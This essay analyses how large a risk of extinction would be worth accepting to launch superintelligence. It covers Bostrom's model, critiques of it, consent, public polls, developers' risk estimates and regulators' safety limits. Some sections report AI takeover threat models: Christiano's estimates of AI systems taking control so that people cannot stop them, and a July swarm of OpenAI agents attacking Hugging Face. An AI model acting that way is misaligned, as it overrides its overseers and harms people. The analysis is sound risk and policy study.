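Every break-even probability comes from averaging the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. Some critics think Bostrom's average omits things people care about, such as humanity's survival. Including them changes the break-even probability but keeps the method. Other critics reject the method itself because they think it is wrong to expose people to a risk of catastrophe without their agreement, however good the average outcome.

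### Concern for children and for humanity

Bostrom's model for people now alive counts only the length and quality of their own lives. Kulveit thought it left out people's wishes for happy children, for humanity's survival, and for a world they understand. On the last point, Bostrom replied that AI could explain things better, and that most people already rely on devices they don't understand.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom posted the paper, imagined that everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. Existing people would lose no years of life, but Habryka is confident that almost any elected politician would still call this a catastrophe.

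Bostrom, who treats concern for existing people as only one part of a wider moral position, answered that governments act more as if they cared about present citizens than as if they cared equally about all possible future people. They spend far more on services for current citizens than on nuclear waste or climate change, and they leave debts for later generations to pay. Habryka replied that the model assumes indifference to extinction, which is very different from caring less about future people.

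Habryka is right about the model, but the effect on the break-even probability depends on how strongly people feel. Let K be the value a person places on humanity's survival, measured in years of their own life. If humanity is sure to survive without a launch, never launching is worth 40 + K years and launching is worth (1 − p)(1,400 + K). The break-even probability is then:

p* = 1,360 / (1,400 + K)

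The table applies this formula, and its equivalent with a 3% discount rate.

| Value placed on humanity's survival | No discounting | 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 44% |
| As much as one's own remaining life | 94% | 28% |
| Ten times as much | 76% | 7% |
| A hundred times as much | 25% | 0.8% |

The commenter who cited falling birth rates as a sign that people care little about the distant future added that they also discount it in their personal finances and keep burning cheap fossil fuels. But one person's savings or family size has almost no effect on whether humanity survives, so these choices are weak evidence of what people would give up to prevent extinction.

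Surveys are more direct evidence. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Participants thought humanity should prevent its own extinction, but they did not find extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that nearly wiped out humanity but allowed it to recover. More of them found extinction uniquely bad when they were asked about an animal species, when extinction involved less direct harm, or when they were prompted to consider long-term consequences. They also found it uniquely bad when it meant losing a utopian future.

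These results suggest that people think first of the immediate deaths, which supports a low K. But Schubert and colleagues found that people care more about extinction when it would destroy a very good future, and a failed launch could destroy one that people might have reached later with safer AI. Neither result gives a number for K.

Concern for future generations can also justify a longer wait before launching superintelligence. Another commenter on Bostrom's paper supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for those generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would be 6% instead of 19%. The wait was at least four years in every case the commenter took from Bostrom's undiscounted results.

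However, 10% of life expectancy in this example is 112 years, almost three times the roughly 40 years people can now expect to have left. If they were willing to give up only four years, a tenth of what they have left now, they would wait a little over two years and launch at a 16% risk.

### Old, sick and poor people

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off strengthens the case for an early launch, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose.

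Bostrom argues that people in rich countries have more years left to live, on average, than people in poor countries, even though poor countries have younger populations. Life expectancy at birth is over 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. The difference in average remaining years is much smaller because of the difference in age.

How priority affects people of different ages depends on what makes someone badly off. Bostrom considers four possibilities:

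| The worse off are people with | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| The fewest years left | Old people | Earlier |
| The fewest years lived so far | Young people | Later |
| The shortest total lives | In rich countries, mainly people around 80 | Earlier |
| Less than a full life of about 70 years | Young people who may die before 70 | Later |

Bostrom rejects counting only the years someone has already lived. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless treated, and a single dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to the dose merely for having lived fewer years so far.

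Comparing total lifespans avoids this problem. In rich countries, it gives most weight to people around 80, because younger people can expect decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer than most people will. In poor countries the pattern is less clear, because many children die in infancy.

Priority alone changes the break-even probability only moderately. In the earlier example, where half the people have 10 years left and half have 60, doubling the weight of those with 10 years left raised it from 55% to 62%. Doubling the weight of those with 60 would lower it to 48%.

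The view that 70 years is a full life can lower the break-even probability much further, because it removes most of the benefit of living longer. In the earlier example, the break-even probability under this view was about 5% for a 33-year-old. It would rise to 53% if life after a launch were twice as good, because better years before 70 would still count.

Bostrom distinguishes this view from "fair innings", the idea in medical ethics that everyone should get a normal lifespan. If people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably grow to 500 years, but a full life would still be about 70 years.

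The argument from priority also assumes that the worse off would share in the benefits. Suppose everyone has 40 years left, but only the richer half would receive 1,400-year lives. At a 3% discount rate, the break-even probability is 28%. Giving the poorer half double weight lowers it to 21%, because they would bear the risk and gain nothing.

Influence over the decision may also be unequal. If the people who control a launch are always fairly young and healthy, they may prefer to wait for decades, and by then others with the same reasons to wait may have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but he worries that it could happen if a single developer or an international body controls the timing.

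### Whether earlier generations should have gambled

Habryka also argued that, by Bostrom's reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked everything for a very small chance of immortality. If they had, humanity would probably have died out long ago.

This exaggerates what the model implies. With 1,400-year lives and no discounting, a gamble between long life and extinction is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 40/1,400, or 2.9%. At a 3% discount rate, the chance must be at least 56%. No earlier generation had a method of extending life with anything like those odds, and until recently people had few ways to put all of humanity at risk.

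The nearest historical precedent is the first nuclear test, though its purpose was not to lengthen lives. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recalls that physicists preparing the test wondered whether it might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question, and their report found this very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". The report is dated 1946, after the test had taken place in July 1945. Häggström finds a similar passage in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model was probably not yet able to replicate itself autonomously and also called for more research.

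Habryka's objection is stronger as a point of principle. Without discounting, the required chance of success falls as the promised lifespan grows. For a life of a million years, a 1 in 25,000 chance of success would be enough to justify the risk.

Expected value can also favor repeating a gamble that usually changes nothing. Suppose each generation could try something with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years, a 10% chance of killing everyone and an 85% chance of having no effect (these numbers are invented). Trying it would give people 104 expected years instead of 40, so each generation would accept if it used expected value as its test. After ten generations, there would be a 54% chance that humanity was extinct and only a 27% chance that people had long lives.

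Each generation in this example would calculate its own interests correctly but leave out everyone who might be born later. The first generation would refuse if it valued humanity's survival at more than 640 years of each person's life. The objection, like Habryka's infertility example, is therefore a reason to include later generations when calculating expected value, but not to stop using expected value.

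### A chance of extinction and the certain death of some

Jones concedes that many people don't consider a 10% chance of extinction equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. For someone who doesn't know whether they would be among the victims, both mean a 10% chance of death. The two differ only for humanity as a whole, because the second leaves survivors.

One commenter confronted Bostrom with a deal that would kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The commenter tried to make the deal as fair as possible by letting a lottery choose the survivors in whole groups of family and friends, and by giving them every other benefit of superintelligence. The commenter still found the deal horrible, though not as bad as a 97% chance of extinction.

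The comparison combines an objection that lowers the break-even probability with one that rejects expected value as the test. Suppose people value humanity's survival as much as 1,400 years of their own life. The break-even probability of extinction then falls from 97% to 49%. But if the deal is instead that a lottery picks a share of people to die and the survivors benefit, the break-even share stays at 97%, because humanity survives whether or not anyone accepts. Concern for the future therefore cannot explain why this deal seems wrong. People who reject it must think that some ways of benefiting survivors are unacceptable even when they raise everyone's life expectancy before the lottery.

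Bostrom's reply that some people object to very unequal outcomes is weak here. If inequality made the deal worse than extinction, the outcome would improve if the surviving 3% died too.

His distinction between killing people and allowing technology to advance is more plausible, because the deal requires someone to kill people deliberately, while the developers of a failed superintelligence would not intend any deaths. But developers who knew the risk was 97% and launched anyway could hardly say they had merely allowed those deaths.

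Lower risks raise the same problem. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, then in Bostrom's undiscounted model, the best time to launch is when it reaches 32%. The corresponding deal would kill about 2.5 billion people.

However, knowing that a policy will kill people does not always rule it out. A vaccine with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal reaction would kill about 8,000 people if everyone in the world took it, and many people would still think it worth offering against a deadly disease. The vaccine differs from the deal in that the risk to each person is tiny and anyone can refuse to take it.

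Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of an AI model killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He considers that a great many for a single product, but he doesn't condemn the release on that basis alone. Philosophers have long disagreed about multiplying a very small probability by a very large gain or loss, as in Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. Doubts about this method weaken arguments that multiply tiny risks by an enormous future population, but they are much less relevant to a 10% or 50% risk of killing everyone now alive.

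Häggström also warns against applying a risk limit separately to every new model. If developers accepted a 2% risk of extinction at each release, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive after 35 releases. An expected value test can avoid this mistake by comparing the risk of each release with the extra benefit it brings, instead of counting the full benefit of superintelligence every time.

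### Consent to the gamble

Häggström begins his paper with a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing the driver and three passengers. Häggström thinks AI developers have an even stronger duty to hold back than the driver does, because they don't know the probability of catastrophe, they put billions of lives at risk, and they haven't asked for permission as the driver did.

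But the jump also fails the expected-value test. Five minutes is about one four-millionth of 40 years, so the break-even probability is about one in four million. To test whether consent matters separately, suppose the passengers have been poisoned and will soon die unless they reach a hospital across the bridge. Jumping would then be a good gamble at a 1% risk, but many people would still think the driver should ask first.

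In medicine, each patient can refuse treatment. Häggström doubts that this rule can apply to projects that affect everyone. Giving each person a veto would amount to a ban on such projects, and a similar rule in the past would have stopped much of the technological progress that made societies rich. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that the term "informed consent" is inappropriate when individuals cannot opt out.

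Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he says developers should obtain the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.

A voting rule can set a lower limit on acceptable risk than averaging does. In the earlier example, where half the people have 10 years left and half have 60, averaging at a 3% discount rate justifies launching at any risk below 55%. If a launch needed a two-thirds majority and everyone voted in their own interest, the limit would be 34%, the break-even probability for those with 60 years left. If it needed unanimity, one person who refused any risk would lower the limit to zero.

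People might also vote for reasons that Bostrom's model omits. Häggström guesses that most would refuse to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey. He considers it paternalistic to reply that people misunderstand their own interests, and he rejects that reply when pursuing longer lives could carry a 95% chance that everyone dies.

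Collective consent protects individuals less than a patient's right to refuse treatment does, because an outvoted minority would still face the risk and children could not vote. No existing institution can hold a free vote of the whole world, and an election in the United States or China would exclude most of the people at risk. These problems make consent hard to obtain, but they do not give developers the right to decide for everyone.

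### Deaths from waiting

The strongest reply to the demand for consent is that delay also imposes deaths on people who have not agreed to it. About 62 million people die each year, some of whom superintelligence might have saved, and nobody asks the dying whether they would rather risk launching it. If a majority votes to wait, an 80-year-old who wanted to launch may lose their only chance of a longer life.

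Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that a moral objection to risking other people's lives would rule out much of ordinary life. Drivers may run someone over, and people who meet for a conversation may pass on the flu. Häggström agrees that zero risk is impossible, since even crossing a street has some tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe.

These examples show that people cannot have a right to be free of every risk, but not that anyone may impose a 10% risk of death on everyone else. Traffic risks are far smaller, most people who face them also benefit from transport, and governments set rules for drivers.

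Bostrom's commenters disagreed about whether delaying a cure harms people. A critic who called the delay only a lost benefit pointed out that a cancer patient can sue a factory whose pollution caused the disease, but not a scientist who retired a year before finding the cure. A supporter of faster AI development compared a government pause to holding a surgeon at gunpoint. The critic answered that force isn't what matters, since a surgeon who abandons a patient mid-operation also does harm.

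The supporter has a point that preventing a rescue can be as bad as causing a death, but a launch would also endanger people other than those it might rescue. If an operation had a 10% chance of killing everyone in the hospital, stopping the surgeon would protect the other patients. The case for stopping is weaker if a successful operation would cure every patient, as Bostrom hopes superintelligence would. Even then, people who expect to live many more years could reasonably refuse a risk that the dying would accept.

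Neither launching nor waiting can have everyone's consent. Waiting lets the survivors choose again later, whereas a failed launch ends all later choices. This is a reason to require broader agreement for launching than for waiting, although people who die before the next decision won't get to choose again. Under this requirement, a person could use a break-even probability to decide how to vote, but a developer could not treat it as permission to launch.

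## Risk levels that the public, developers and regulators accept

Statements about acceptable AI risk differ by many orders of magnitude. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, would limit the yearly chance of extinction to between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Aaronson would accept about 2% in exchange for knowledge. Several heads of AI companies put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more and keep building more powerful systems. Pollsters have mostly asked the public whether AI should slow down or wait, and the answers are weaker evidence of what risk people would accept than they seem.

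### Polls on waiting for safer AI

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, polled 2,000 US adults in the autumn of 2025 and gave them short definitions of the terms. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible".

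The 64% combines people who may have very different break-even probabilities. Those who answer "never" apparently think the risk outweighs any benefit, or object for other reasons, such as the concentration of power. Those who want to wait are expressing a view about timing. In Bostrom's undiscounted model, a person with a break-even probability of 97% would still wait at any risk above 3.4% if safety research halved the risk each year. For AI at the level of human experts, the institute reports the two answers separately, with 17% saying never and 40% saying not until it is proven safe. The question also doesn't specify how small a risk would count as safe.

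In September 2026 the polling company Public First surveyed Americans online for Politico. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Russian state news article that gives no sample size, reports that 48% agreed with pausing work on more advanced AI because existing systems were already advanced enough, while 31% wanted to continue because of the benefits. In a separate choice, 43% preferred safety even if the United States fell behind other countries, and 37% would accept the risk to keep the American lead.

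That 37% may not include anyone who would knowingly accept a moderate risk of extinction. In the same poll, 15% thought the risk that AI would destroy humanity was small, 7% saw none and about 15% gave no answer. These groups also add up to 37%, so they could be the same people. The wording of the pause question causes a different problem, since someone could agree that today's AI is good enough without being worried about extinction.

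The timing may also have affected the answers. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger's extinction estimate followed, and Public First began its survey on 13 September.

Other polls also found support for caution:

- Gallup found that 80% of US adults would keep government rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. Some of the 80% may care mainly about their data.
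- The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. A person can be very concerned about a 1% risk and still accept it.
- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, which suggests that many see some benefit worth having.
- Over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, according to Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. Opposition to companies doing it need not mean opposition to anyone ever doing it.

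To measure a break-even probability, a pollster would have to describe the benefits and the alternative, then vary only the risk. For example, the pollster could ask people to suppose that success would give everyone 200 years of healthy life, that refusing would leave medicine as it is, and that there would be no later chance to launch. People would then say whether they would go ahead at a risk of 1%, 5% or 20%. Repeating the questions with a ten-year wait for safer AI as the alternative would measure the immediate-launch threshold. The pollster would also need to ask whether people believe the promised benefits, since many might not.

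### Developers who continue despite a stated risk

*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), an interview with Russell, lists Amodei's 25% alongside estimates of 20% from Elon Musk and 10% from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites an earlier range of 10% to 25% from Amodei and quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Growiec and Prettner observe that such leaders are still developing AI at full speed.

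These leaders' break-even probabilities could still be below 10% or 25%, because each leader decides only whether one company takes part and expects others to build AI anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk would be 30% if a careful company stays out and 25% if it takes part. Even someone with a break-even probability of 2% should still want the company to take part, although they would much rather that nobody built superintelligence.

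In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), Anthropic's chief executive justifies the company on the grounds that a careful developer can lower the overall risk by setting an example that competitors have to match. He concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic's race to superintelligence encourages others to race, and that even its best safety practices are woefully inadequate. If Mowshowitz is right, the careful company could raise the risk from 25% to 30%, and the same argument would count against taking part.

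Amodei gives a condition for stopping instead of a percentage. He believes developers can build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He also rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the right choices can make the risks "very small". This is a fair criticism of now-or-never calculations. But a developer who can lower the risk still has to decide how low it must be before launching, and "very small" could mean 1% or one in a million.

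Dario Amodei's proposals for legislation also leave open how much risk is acceptable. They would let the government block the training or release of a model that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, supports this power but expects contested judgement calls because nobody can measure the risk well.

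### Amodei's case for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could outrun researchers' ability to understand and control it. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

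He takes the benefits of AI seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. In the November essay, he cites these benefits as a reason to oppose a pause, along with the danger that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. In September he argued that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk, but he did not compare the lives lost to delay with the lives saved by greater safety.

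In Bostrom's undiscounted model, if a launch today had a 25% chance of killing everyone, a two-year delay would raise the life expectancy of people now alive as long as it lowered the risk below 21.3%. A one-year delay would have to lower it below 23.2%. A large reduction in risk would easily meet both conditions, so a person could accept Bostrom's case for saving people now alive and still agree with Amodei about slowing down.

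Anthropic's measures would delay dangerous AI by much less than a year. The company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable AI, and Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, since other research continues. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days.

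In Bostrom's model, a 37-day delay would be worthwhile if it lowered a 25% risk of extinction by more than about 0.2 percentage points. Critics object that the measure does too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

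### A current takeover estimate beside the thresholds

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, said in a November 2026 lecture that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people could no longer stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

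Christiano estimated the risk of AI takeover on a podcast a week later, speaking as a private citizen. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano put the risk over the next year nearer 10% than 1%, and "significantly more than" 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he put the three-year risk near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps.

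Break-even probabilities should be compared with the risk if superintelligence is launched. Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if the industry does not slow down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, dividing a 10% chance of takeover by that one-in-three chance gives a 30% risk per launch. This figure is rough and probably low, because he expected a risk well above 10% in a race.

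A takeover also differs from extinction. The table uses Greenblatt's guess that a takeover would kill about half of humanity and assumes that the survivors live out ordinary lives. The last row instead assumes that a takeover destroys all the value of the future.

| Benefits counted and alternative to launching | Highest tolerable chance of takeover |
|---|---|
| 10% growth (γ = 2), never launching | 9% |
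| 10% growth and doubled lifespans (γ = 2), never launching | 45% |
| 1,400-year lives, 3% discounting, never launching | 61% |
| 1,400-year lives, no discounting, never launching | 99% |
| 1,400-year lives, 3% discounting, waiting while risk falls 10% a year | 21% |
| 1,400-year lives, 3% discounting, waiting while risk falls 50% a year | 4.5% |
| Future generations, 0.1% background risk, waiting while risk falls 10% a year | 0.9% |

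A 30% chance of takeover is tolerable only in the three rows that count much longer lives and compare launching with never launching. If waiting is possible, someone who expects 1,400-year lives should launch at a 30% risk only if safety research lowers the risk by less than about 6% a year. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can prevent theft, which he thinks could take 6 to 12 months. In the undiscounted model, waiting a year would benefit people alive today if it cut the risk of takeover from 30% to 28%.

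Many forecasters give lower figures. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026 users of the prediction platform Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI contributing about three percentage points. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) recounts a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. The median is close to the 4.9% risk that growth alone could justify in Jones's model, and the mean is more than three times that figure. But the survey is old, and respondents were not asked to assume a launch.

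### Safety limits for aircraft, nuclear plants and AI

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants accept only far smaller risks. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), US aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion per flight hour. The British nuclear regulator considers a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

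AI companies rarely set a limit on the chance of catastrophe they would accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that they mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Many also judge a model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, but they choose different baselines. Neither method requires a company to decide what chance of catastrophe is acceptable.

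Russell wants developers to prove that the risk of losing control is below a fixed limit before they release a system. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI*, he takes one in ten million a year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. He sets the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times lower, at one in 100 million to one in a billion a year, because extinction would be far worse. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports a meltdown limit of one in a million, but his extinction limit of one in 100 million matches the upper end of Russell's range.

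Russell concludes that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Given his limits on acceptable risk, that implies a yearly extinction risk of about 0.1%. If the risk were 10%, as some chief executives suggest, and spread evenly over ten years, AI would be about 1 million to 10 million times too dangerous. The AI Futures Project proposes a cap of 1% a month for each company, which would permit a risk of about 11% a year, far above Russell's limits.

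His limits are strict about probability but lenient about expected deaths. A one-in-ten-million annual chance of a meltdown that killed 10,000 people would mean one expected death every thousand years, whereas a one-in-a-billion annual chance of extinction would mean about eight every year.

It would also be very hard to show that an AI system met the limit. Engineers would need about three million trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in a million, and they cannot run trials in which a failure would mean human extinction. Developers would instead need a convincing theoretical argument that their system was safe. Russell accepts this difficulty, though for now his limit would amount to a ban. In a statement published by the campaign group ControlAI, he says developers cannot comply with any effective regulation because "they do not understand what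 they are building".

### Why regulators' limits are so much lower

Most of the gap between these limits and the models' figures comes from how much people would lose by forgoing the technology. Suppose a nuclear plant saves each nearby resident $100 a year compared with the next-best source of electricity. If a statistical life is worth $10 million, the saving justifies an extra yearly risk of death of one in 100,000, which lies between the two British limits. This break-even risk is tiny because a society loses little by forgoing one plant. It is much higher in Bostrom's model because people who forgo superintelligence lose 97% of the life they could have had.

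Regulators can also demand a safer design, often at modest cost, which lowers the risk they need to accept. In Bostrom's model, the option of waiting for safer AI also lowers the acceptable risk, but not nearly enough to produce a limit like Russell's. If research cut the risk by 91% a year, the highest risk at which people now alive would do better to launch immediately than to wait would fall to 1%. For that threshold to fall to one in a million, the risk would have to halve every 15 minutes.

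Counting future generations can justify a much lower limit on acceptable risk. If humanity has a billion good years ahead, launching a year sooner justifies an extra extinction risk of only about one in a billion, which is the stricter end of Russell's range. Someone who doesn't count future generations needs another reason to set the limit that low.

One such reason is that regulators try to protect people who did not choose the risk. A resident whose electricity bill the plant does not lower has a break-even risk of zero, however much everyone else saves. A low limit for everyone keeps the risk to these people small without the regulator having to identify them.

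Ordinary safety rules also assume that going without the technology is fairly safe, which Bostrom disputes. Medicine may be a closer comparison than nuclear power, because regulators let dying patients take drugs that would be too dangerous for healthy people. Nearly three-quarters of the people in the Future of Life Institute's poll wanted AI to be regulated like drugs. But unlike a patient offered a drug, nobody could opt out of the launch of superintelligence.
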